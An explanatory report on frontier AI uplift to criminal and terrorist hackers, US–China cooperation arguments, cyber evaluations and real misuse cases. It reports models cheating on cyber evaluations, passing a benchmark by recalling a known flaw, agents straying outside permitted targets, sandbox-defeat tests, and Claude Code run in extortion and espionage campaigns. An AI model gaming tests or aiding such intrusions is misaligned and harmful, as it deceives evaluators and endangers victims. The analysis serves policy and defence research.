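# Criminal and terrorist use of frontier AI for cyberattacks, and whether talks between great powers could reduce the risk

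## The argument that great powers share this threat

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can now find flaws in software and write code that exploits them with little human help. Software makers use this ability to repair their products, but attackers can also use it to break into them. Since 2025 some writers and officials have argued that criminal and terrorist groups will obtain this ability, that this threatens both the United States and China, and that the two rivals should therefore cooperate to keep it from these groups. They draw on the example of nuclear nonproliferation, in which hostile governments worked together to keep dangerous materials from third parties.

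### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break into a system. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses one. Attackers especially prize "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had no days to repair. Even after the maker issues a repair, called a patch, each machine stays open to attack until its operator installs it.

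Agents matter here because a real break-in takes many steps. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. The important measure for security is uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with a model than with their existing tools.

Access depends on how a company distributes its model. A hosted model runs on its maker's or a partner's computers, so the maker can watch how customers use it and withdraw access. The maker can also add safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and account checks, to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, and run the model on suitable hardware, and nobody can recall the copies. The capability lag is the time between the best hosted model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it.

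Criminal and terrorist groups are non-state actors, meaning they do not act for a government. Criminals want money, and one of their main ways of getting it is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Gangs often steal the files too and threaten to publish them. Specialists divide the work. Developers write the ransomware and rent it out for a share of the takings, affiliates carry out the attacks, brokers sell ready-made access to company networks, and launderers move the money. Criminals can therefore already buy most of the skills they lack, so an AI model helps them only to the extent that it is cheaper, faster or better than what they can buy.

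Terrorists want fear or political effect, so an irreversible attack may suit them better than one that ends in a ransom payment. The argument is weaker for state proxies, which are formally independent groups that a government directs, pays or tolerates. A government has little reason to help disarm a group that serves it.

### The column of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that the company gave it only to a consortium of about 40 technology companies. That week the New York Times published the best-known version of the argument, a column by its foreign affairs columnist, Thomas Friedman, originally headlined *Anthropic's restraint is a terrifying warning sign*. Friedman developed the argument with Craig Mundie, a former director of research and strategy at Microsoft.

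Friedman writes that breaking into major infrastructure used to take experts or an intelligence service. If a model like Mythos became widely available, he argues, the ability would pass to "every criminal actor, terrorist organisation and country, no matter how small." Both superpowers would then face criminals inside their borders and terrorists outside them. He concludes that no country can solve the problem alone and that the solution must begin with the United States and China. He adds that such a model could become a greater threat to each of them than they are to each other. The case for cooperation does not depend on that last claim, because two rivals can gain from working together on a danger much smaller than their rivalry.

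Mundie's proposal has three steps, for responsible governments to take together with the companies that build AI tools and software infrastructure:

1. They should "carefully control the release of these new superintelligent models" and see that the models reach only "the most responsible governments and companies."
2. They should use the time this buys to distribute defensive tools to good actors, so that the software running key infrastructure can have its flaws found and fixed "before hackers inevitably get these tools one way or another."
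3. Together with China and every other responsible country, they should set up secure spaces inside all the important networks, public and private. Trusted companies and governments "can move all their critical services" into these spaces, out of reach of future hacking attacks.

The word "inevitably" suggests that Mundie expects control only to buy time for repairs, not to keep the tools from criminals for good. He names China only in the last step, and Washington could take the other two with its own companies. He does not say who would decide which governments count as responsible, or whether Beijing would be among them.

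### Earlier and later versions

A year earlier, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had given a fuller account of this common interest, arguing that "all nations have an interest in limiting the AI capabilities of terrorists." Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that superpowers can deter one another with threats because each has something to lose. Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so governments have to limit their capabilities instead of relying on deterrence.

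Hendrycks and colleagues propose three measures. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, much as they track enriched uranium. Companies would guard model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal staff from stealing them. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that companies could also stop a rival superpower. Companies would also build safeguards into the models they serve and check the identity of customers who need riskier abilities. Guarding weights matters most for cyberattacks, because weights cannot be recalled once someone has published them.

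They also do not trust defence alone, because power and water systems often run for years on unpatched software, either because operators cannot interrupt service or because the supplier has gone out of business. A web browser that updates itself every few weeks is far safer. They hold that governments should limit the spread of a technology that could cause catastrophe and favours the attacker.

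Hendrycks and colleagues cite as precedent American cooperation with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms, which they attribute to self-preservation. After the Soviet collapse, the United States helped to contain unsecured Russian uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme. The analogy is weaker for hacking than for weapons materials. Their example of an international red line is a ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist, and they propose no such line for models that hack. They also treat China, within one chapter, as both a partner in guarding chips and a destination for smuggled ones.

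In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, published in September 2025, Friedman predicted that AI would "super-empower" thieves, hackers and terrorists, who would destabilise both countries long before the two fought a war. Mundie's remedy then was for AI to regulate AI, through a "trust adjudicator" inside every AI-enabled system that checked each action against national laws and, where there were none, against widely held moral principles. Three working groups, on technology, law and diplomacy, would negotiate the scheme on the model of Soviet-American arms control. By April 2026 this had given way to the far more modest measures of controlled release, repair and protected networks, which engineers know how to begin.

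A month after the Mythos column, in The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), Friedman and Mundie added an explanation of how the new attackers differ from the old ones. The two governments had long probed each other's networks, Mundie said, but each knew that if it turned off the other's electricity it would lose its own; a small group has no power grid to lose. Friedman also extended his proposal to companies, asking the two governments to work with seven AI firms, four American and three Chinese. By September, in *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (2026), Friedman was urging Presidents Trump and Xi to act before a crisis forced them to.

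### Five premises, and what would count against them

Friedman moves quickly from a frightening model to a diplomatic programme. Written out, the route has five premises:

1. Frontier models can now do the work of skilled attackers.
2. Criminal and terrorist groups will get such models.
3. The United States and China are both exposed.
4. The two can limit access better together than apart.
5. Talks can bring that about.

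The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* relays Anthropic's report that engineers with no formal security training set Mythos to work overnight and woke to a complete, working exploit. This is striking early evidence that models can do the work of skilled attackers, but the engineers worked at an AI company and had no defenders to get past. The argument for a shared threat would weaken if models added little to the tools attackers already have, or if they helped defenders more than attackers. Anthropic's researchers expect models to help defenders more eventually, according to Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled*, but only after a transition that could be long and damaging. If the transition were short, the danger might pass before diplomats agreed on anything.

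*How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, gives reason to think that criminal and terrorist groups will get access to such models. Schneier notes that Britain's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, comparable in capability to Mythos, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. But groups with access may not use the models, and it would count against the premise if gangs kept earning well from older methods and saw no need to change, or if account checks caught most of those who tried. Terrorist use would need separate evidence, because a ransomware gang's success with a model would show that the tool works, but not whether a terrorist group has the people or the wish to use it.

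The argument is strongest on shared exposure to attack. In *Anthropic's Mythos model will make every country more vulnerable to economic disruption*, Yang and Zhang reach the same conclusion as Friedman by different reasoning. They argue that an attacker needs only one flaw and can strike at once, while a company has to find money, staff and approval for every repair. The damage would then spread through trade. If an attack on China's energy system closed its factories, other countries would soon run short of medicines and industrial parts, as they did during the COVID-19 lockdowns. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, describes how a small Californian firm simulated a major breach of WeChat, the app on which much of Chinese daily life depends. Its owner, Tencent, has since mitigated the risk. She also reports that China's minister of state security ranked cyber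 threats second among AI dangers, behind deepfakes and influence operations that could upset social stability. The premise of shared exposure would be weaker if tolerated gangs attacked mainly one of the two countries, because the other might then see the threat as its rival's problem rather than a common one.

The case for acting together is that a criminal refused by every American company can turn to an equally capable Chinese model, or the reverse, so a restriction in one country works only until the other catches up. Scott Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, makes the related point that a model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. But if developers in other countries can match these models, or if capable weights are already in circulation, a joint restriction achieves little more than a national one. An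 article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues that policy should therefore prepare for a world in which everyone has a model of this kind. On that view, the money should go to fixing software vulnerabilities, which each country can do without the other.

Talks also face suspicion about their purpose. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. She suggests a modest aim for talks, which is for each side to learn enough about what the other fears, and what it is doing about it, to keep suspicion from making both reckless. Evidence that either government used the talks to extract trade concessions, or could not bind its own companies, would weaken the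 case for talks. So would evidence that the companies would have restricted their models anyway.

### Replies to the column

Robert Wright, who writes the NonZero newsletter, was among the first to endorse Friedman's call. In *The future arrived this week*, Wright (2026) also predicted that others would call cooperation unrealistic and say America must race harder. Two weeks later he pointed to examples of that reaction. Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, had dismissed the idea that dialogue could stop states from hacking each other, and said such hacking was nothing like a pandemic, which threatens everyone. Two former Biden administration officials, Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer, had discussed Mythos on the same podcast and stressed keeping an American lead, without raising an international agreement. A third former Biden official, Chris McGuire, wanted tighter controls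 on chip exports to China.

Wright (2026), in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, used game theory to answer Schneider. A game is zero-sum when one side's loss is always the other's gain, but Wright describes two outcomes in which both powers lose. In one, a non-state group gets hold of self-replicating AI hackers whose damage crosses borders. In the other, one power mistakes a computer failure for the start of an attack and strikes back. He argues that since both powers want to avoid these outcomes, self-interest should in theory lead them to cooperate, as it should in a pandemic. Only the first scenario is about criminals and terrorists, though the second is a reason for the governments to be able to reach each other quickly, whoever caused the failure. Schneider was talking about espionage between states, which Friedman had not proposed to end.

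Wright's point refutes the claim that there is nothing to negotiate, but it does not show that cooperation would hold. In the simplest case, the two governments are alike. Each would lose *c* in sales and influence by restricting its companies' most dangerous models. Each gains *b* if both restrict, and a smaller amount *p* if only one does. Both are better off restricting together than doing nothing whenever *b* is greater than *c*. But a government that expects the other to restrict gets *b* − *c* if it also restricts and *p* if it does not. If *p* is larger, it will leave its companies' models unrestricted, even though both governments face the threat.

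Here *p* is the value of the delay from one country's restriction alone. When the other country's models are close behind, *p* is small and each country benefits from joining in, so the main obstacle is a lack of confidence that the other will do the same. Talks can help build that confidence, but success is much harder when each side would rather leave the restricting to the other.

*Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, a post on the security practitioner's blog flyingpenguin, is a hostile reply. Much of it attacks Mundie's record at Microsoft, which has no bearing on whether he is right about Mythos. It fairly points out that Friedman cites no other technical source, and that security teams were automating the search for flaws long before 2026. It also finds a contradiction in asking China to collaborate on AI while Washington restricts its supply of chips. Gina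 Raimondo, who oversaw such restrictions as commerce secretary, disagrees. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026), she proposes outcompeting China on the technology while working with it on the risks. The two policies are consistent in principle, but Beijing has to believe that the cooperation is not a cover for the competition.

Other critics object to leaving the matter to two governments. Wright wants all nations to build rules together. Project Syndicate's *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (2026) disputes that the race has only two players. Asia Research Institute's earlier *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argued that both superpowers had chosen self-interest, so building safety frameworks now fell to "middle powers" in Europe, Asia and elsewhere. African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world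 safer* takes a position between these. It argues that no mandatory global regime can work without Washington and Beijing, but that private companies make the decisions that matter and governments must hold them to account as well. Consistent with this, Anthropic, rather than either government, decided who could use Mythos in April 2026.

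## How to measure what a model adds to an attacker

Whether Anthropic was right to hold Mythos back depends on the model's uplift, meaning how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. One impressive break-in cannot establish uplift, because the attacker might have got in anyway. Researchers approach the question in three ways. Some run trials in which only half the participants have a model. These trials measure uplift directly but take months. Others test how far an agent gets alone in a practice network or against real software in a laboratory. These tests are quick to repeat, but they show only what the model can do, which leaves its uplift unknown. A third group builds risk models, which turn test scores into an estimate of yearly harm. These estimates come closest to the harm that governments care about, but they depend most on guesswork.

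### Trials with people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three chains of challenges, each making up a complete attack. Half the participants could use leading chatbots of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants.

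Most of the differences were not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could have produced them. But splitting 157 people by skill and access to AI leaves only a few dozen in each group, and a trial that small can easily miss a real effect of 18 points. The novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues take this to mean that the chatbots helped more by giving people enough grounding and motivation to carry on than by helping with each later step. Safeguards also slowed people down. The models refused at least one query from half of the participants who had AI, and two-fifths of those had to follow up three or more times.

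These results were already out of date when RAND published them in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of the same challenges on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Human participants had been given eight hours. The agent's instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person intervened only when a process hung. No novices took part, so this was not a second trial. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install the agent could do the same, which is reasonable for a practice challenge in which the agent does all the work.

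Other comparisons suggest that skilled people gain more. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a three-day contest that the training company Hack The Box held for 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a good deal from the agents, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Agents were not randomly assigned, so the teams that used them may have differed from the rest in other ways.

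In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, in 20 pairs by experience. They randomly assigned one member of each pair to work with Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other to work without AI. After eight hours on a practice network, the testers with the model had more valid findings on more machines, and more of them had found weaknesses in the internal network, which outsiders could not reach directly. However, the highest individual score came from a tester without the model. The agent working alone, on the same testing budget, gained no foothold on any internal machine. Testers with the model also strayed outside the permitted targets far more often, which is a serious fault in professional work but would not hinder a criminal.

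These findings conflict less than they seem to, because whether novices or skilled users gain more depends on how hard the target is. When an agent can finish a task alone, its user's skill hardly matters. When the task is slightly too hard for the agent, only a skilled user can supply what it lacks. As models improve, more targets come within a novice's reach.

### Agents on their own

Most of the evidence on frontier models comes from tests with no human attacker. The simplest are capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained puzzles where the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a practice network of several machines, where the model must chain many steps together. In exploit benchmarks, the model gets a known vulnerability and must write a working exploit. In the most realistic tests, the model gets current software or hardware and must find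 its own way in.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

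Ten attempts are too few for small differences between models on this cyber range to mean much. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two successes in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same range, and AISI later reported three. The finding that a model can finish the range at all is firmer.

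AISI tracks the trend in models' cyber capability by measuring the length of task they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the institute first estimated that task length was doubling every 8 months, then revised this to every 4.7 months by February. The revised rate implies nearly sixfold growth in a year, up from just under threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

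The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures how well models write exploits. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program whose maintainers had already scanned it with other AI tools.

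Newer models have gone further. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The security company Irregular has tested both companies' models on CyScenarioBench, in which a model must complete a multi-stage operation. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 59% for Astra. The table adds results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model.

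| Test and tester | What the model must do | Earlier result | Newer result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (AISI) | Take over a simulated corporate network | Mythos Preview, April: 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview, newer version: 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (AISI) | Attack a simulated industrial control system | No model succeeded | Mythos Preview, newer version: 3 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete a multi-stage operation | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27% | GPT-6 Astra: 59% |
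| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Reach security objectives on real software and hardware | GPT-5.6 Sol: 34 of 226 | GPT-6 Astra: 86 of 226 |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Defeat components of the kind used to isolate programs | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 22 | GPT-6 Astra: 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Work out how a program functions without its source code | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 99.2% |

OpenAI's own experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, with up to 64 copies working at once. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser in 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some of the usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access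 into full control. Irregular estimated that each solved challenge cost about a third as much with Astra as with its predecessor, assuming the same price per unit of text.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart to AISI, scores models on a common scale, where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solves half the tasks would therefore solve about 91% of them with 400 points more. The scores are only as reliable as the tests behind them, and CAISI's preliminary score for the Chinese model Kimi K3 is especially uncertain because it comes from one benchmark of 41 tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight Chinese model, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, one of the two models with which RAND solved its challenges for less than $20.

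### How the tests mislead

AISI's ranges contain no defenders, so nobody removes the intruder, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Because of this gap, which The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also stresses, AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. One of Irregular's results suggests that defenders would make a difference. Astra succeeded every time on short challenges in finding flaws and in simulated network attacks, but scored only 52% on challenges in evading detection, against 51% for its predecessor. Criminals can choose their victims, though, and many small firms have nobody watching their networks at night, so the missing defenders matter more for a forecast about banks or power grids than for one about ransomware in general.

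Tests also stop measuring improvement once models reach the maximum score. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models now master within months tests that were meant to last for years. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks can't measure how much better the next model is. OpenAI has retired two of its older tests for the same reason. The same problem weakens Schneier's evidence that GPT-5.5 was as capable as Mythos. Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the first benchmarks used to compare the two, and that some of the comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview. On harder tests, the version that Anthropic's partners received was clearly better at writing exploits.

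A model may get a perfect score by remembering known flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known browser flaws, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different, published one. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about such flaws in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test with 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra scored 39% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the published figures. A difference in scoring may explain part of the drop, because the 100% figure pools five attempts at each flaw, while OpenAI describes the new results as rates of complete success. While taking the new test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws, which it cannot have remembered. Cheating is a related worry, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in every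 one of its cyber evaluations.

Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits each task in its trend series to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. On the ranges it allows 100 million, and performance was still rising at that limit. A well-funded attacker could use more tokens. But an ordinary customer gets less from a model than the tests suggest. OpenAI measured Astra's exploit-writing with the wider access it gives approved defenders, so the score doesn't show what a criminal with a new account could get from the model.

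The most important limitation of these tests for judging crime is that they stop early. A capture-the-flag task ends when the model retrieves the text, and The Last Ones ends when it controls the network. A ransomware gang has earned nothing at that point and still has to find files worth stealing, frighten the victim into paying, and launder the money. If a gang's negotiators can handle only five victims a month, a model that doubles its break-ins may add little to its income. An attacker who only wants to shut a company down has less left to do, so a range is a better guide to how much a model would help them.

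### Company thresholds

AI companies use such tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Twelve have published frameworks for managing severe risks. Typically, a company sets a level of ability in advance and commits to certain protections if a model reaches it. OpenAI has two such levels for cyber abilities, High and Critical. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, and Astra is the first model it has placed at Critical.

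A model reaches the Critical level if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected and important real systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when told only the goal.

Much depends on what counts as a "hardened" system, meaning one with extra protection against attack. OpenAI's experts judged that Astra had broken a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's top category. The two testers may have defined "hardened" differently, or the long runs with dozens of agents may have made the difference. OpenAI took the cautious reading and delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened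 its safeguards, but a company in a greater hurry could have interpreted the same results as less worrying.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that thresholds often rely on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

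### From test scores to expected harm

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) raises a more basic objection to thresholds: they measure ability but not risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk. The paper instead estimates yearly damage in dollars from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

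They applied it to nine scenarios:

- amateurs who send phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money;
- criminals who steal data using passwords they have bought;
- brokers who break into networks and sell the access;
- groups that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic;
- ransomware gangs that attack small companies;
- ransomware gangs that attack large companies;
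- highly capable teams that sabotage small infrastructure sites;
- highly capable teams that sabotage large ones;
- leading intelligence services that spy.

None of the nine is specifically about terrorists. The sabotage scenarios come closest, but they assume attackers only one level below the most capable state operations.

To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues split it into steps, assume that every step has to work, and multiply the steps' probabilities. Small improvements across the steps therefore compound. An attack of ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working, succeeds 35% of the time. If each step's chance rises to 95%, the attack succeeds 60% of the time.

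The baseline came from data on attacks from before criminals made much use of AI. Nine security experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular benchmark tasks, discussed their answers, and estimated again. This took so much work that they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For all nine scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts.

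Where simulated and human experts could be compared, their probabilities differed by no more than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, these differences compounded, and the human experts expected a much larger total rise in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The results across the nine scenarios come from the simulated experts, so they may well be too low.

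With the AI of late 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline data, which cut off some of the highest values and lowered the average. No single factor drove the increases in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest contributor, because the simulated experts expected police attention and a shortage of infrastructure to limit attackers. AI helped most with the steps of getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

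The paper's "state of the art" is out of date. It referred to one model that solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and another that solved 12.5% of BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had a nearly perfect score on Cybench. On that benchmark at least, models have reached the level the paper treated as a future case, for which it estimated significantly higher harm. The paper also assumes that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, which makes its estimates too high for hosted models whose safeguards work. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their method is more useful for showing which assumptions people disagree about.

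### A worked example

The basic formula is simple enough to use by hand:

expected yearly harm = groups × attempts per group × success rate × damage per success

The numbers in this table are illustrative and describe no real population of criminals.

| Case | Groups | Attempts each | Success rate | Successes | Damage per success | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced groups without models | 100 | 10 | 5% | 50 | $1 million | $50 million |
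| Experienced groups with models | 100 | 20 | 7.5% | 150 | $1 million | $150 million |
| Newcomers, minor damage | 200 | 20 | 2% | 80 | $100,000 | $8 million |
| Newcomers, major damage | 200 | 20 | 2% | 80 | $1 million | $80 million |

In this example, models triple the harm from experienced groups by doubling their attempts and raising their success rate by half. Murray and colleagues divide such an increase among its causes by comparing logarithms. By that method, the extra attempts account for 63% of the rise and the higher success rate for 37%.

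The newcomers carry out 80 successful attacks that would not otherwise have happened, nearly as many as the 100 that models add for the experienced groups. Whether the newcomers matter as much depends on how much damage each of their attacks does. If each does $100,000 of damage, the newcomers add $8 million, compared with $100 million from the experienced groups, and a government would do best to concentrate on the experienced groups. At $1 million per attack the newcomers add $80 million, and at $1.25 million the two contributions are equal. At $100,000 per attack, it would take 2,500 newcomers to match the increase from the experienced groups.

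Trials and agent tests help to estimate the success rate, and falling costs suggest that attempts could rise, but none of the tests measures how much damage each successful attack does. That depends on whether newcomers can pick victims who will pay and hire specialists to negotiate and launder the payments. Evidence on this, and on how many newcomers there are, has to come from real attacks.

Terrorism is even harder to fit into the formula. Suppose, again for illustration, that one group makes one attempt a year with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, as much as models added for all the experienced groups, yet in most decades nothing would happen. If a model raised the chance to 2%, the expected harm would double. AISI's published range results are based on ten attempts, but a tester would need more than two thousand attempts at each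 rate to reliably tell a 1% success rate from a 2% one.

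## What criminal and terrorist groups have gained so far

Reports of real attacks can show what tests leave out, such as which attackers use the models, whom they target and whether they make money. But AI companies, security firms and government agencies each see a different part of an attack, and they often have to guess whether the attacker used AI at all.

### Who sees what

AI companies have the best evidence of what a model did, because they can read the usage records for the models they host. They know much less about what happened to the victim, and nothing about attacks that used another company's model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, which examined Anthropic's first year of misuse reports, points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers. Anthropic's data therefore probably understates what the most capable attackers do. Companies also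 choose which cases to publish, and a dramatic case embarrasses a company but also advertises its model.

Police and security firms start with the victim's network and have to infer whether an AI agent carried out the attack. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, lists fast decisions, quick changes after a failed attempt and the use of newly discovered passwords as common signs of an AI agent. (The White House has ordered US agencies to call all AI "super intelligence".) Ordinary attack programs are fast too. Suppose that agents carry out 100 of every 1,000 attacks, and that 90 of those 100 show such signs, as do 90 of the other 900. An investigator who attributed every attack with these signs to an agent would be wrong half the time. Investigators learn more when they get hold of an attacker's machines,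 where they can see which model was running.

National agencies have the widest view because they gather reports from many victims and firms. But they seldom publish counts, and they learn only about attacks that someone noticed.

### The cases of 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) reported the best-documented criminal case, which is also one of the earliest. A criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from organisations in several countries and extort money from them. The Japan Times (2025) reported at least 17 victims in about a month, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency from victims.

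According to Anthropic, Claude helped with the break-ins. It also went through stolen financial records to judge how much a victim might pay and drafted the demands, work for which a gang would otherwise need experienced people. The case does not show how much difference Claude made, because nobody knows how many of the 17 victims the same person would have reached without a model. It also does not show that any victim paid.

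The same report described a ransomware seller in Britain who, in Anthropic's judgement, could not have produced working ransomware without Claude. The seller offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. This is closer to evidence of uplift, since the model apparently let someone without the skill to make ransomware become a supplier. But the buyers could probably have rented something better from an established gang, which would make the uplift matter less.

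In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more ambitious campaign, in which a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that turned out not to work.

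This was a state operation, so it is not evidence that criminals were doing the same. The operators had experience, infrastructure and the time to build software that let the model run attack tools by itself. But the campaign provides evidence that laboratory tests did not, because it took place on real networks with real defenders. Criminals could already rent a capable model, but the campaign suggested that they lacked the software around it, which few of them could build. That obstacle would disappear as soon as somebody published such software.

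### Familiar methods at higher speed

Other companies' reports describe more modest uses. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026), an independent researcher's survey of public evidence, cites OpenAI's finding that malicious users often work faster with methods they already know, rather than gaining new abilities from the model alone. It also cites Microsoft's 2025 account of automated phishing and faster exploitation of known security gaps. Google's threat intelligence group reported in February 2026 that one underground service, sold as a custom-built criminal AI, actually ran on commercial models, including Google's own.

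In Anthropic's data, the use of models to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6%. Mishcon de Reya takes this as a sign that attackers have moved on to more serious uses. That is possible, but phishers may have switched to another model, since almost any model can write a convincing email.

Many criminals also have little need for the skill at which frontier models have improved most. Koch cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that 81% of intrusions with a person at the keyboard involved no malicious software. Attackers often impersonate staff to a help desk or use stolen passwords, and those who can log in this way do not need to find a new flaw in a browser. Even so, the telecoms company Verizon reported in 2025 that the exploitation of vulnerabilities had risen by 34%.

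### The autumn of 2026

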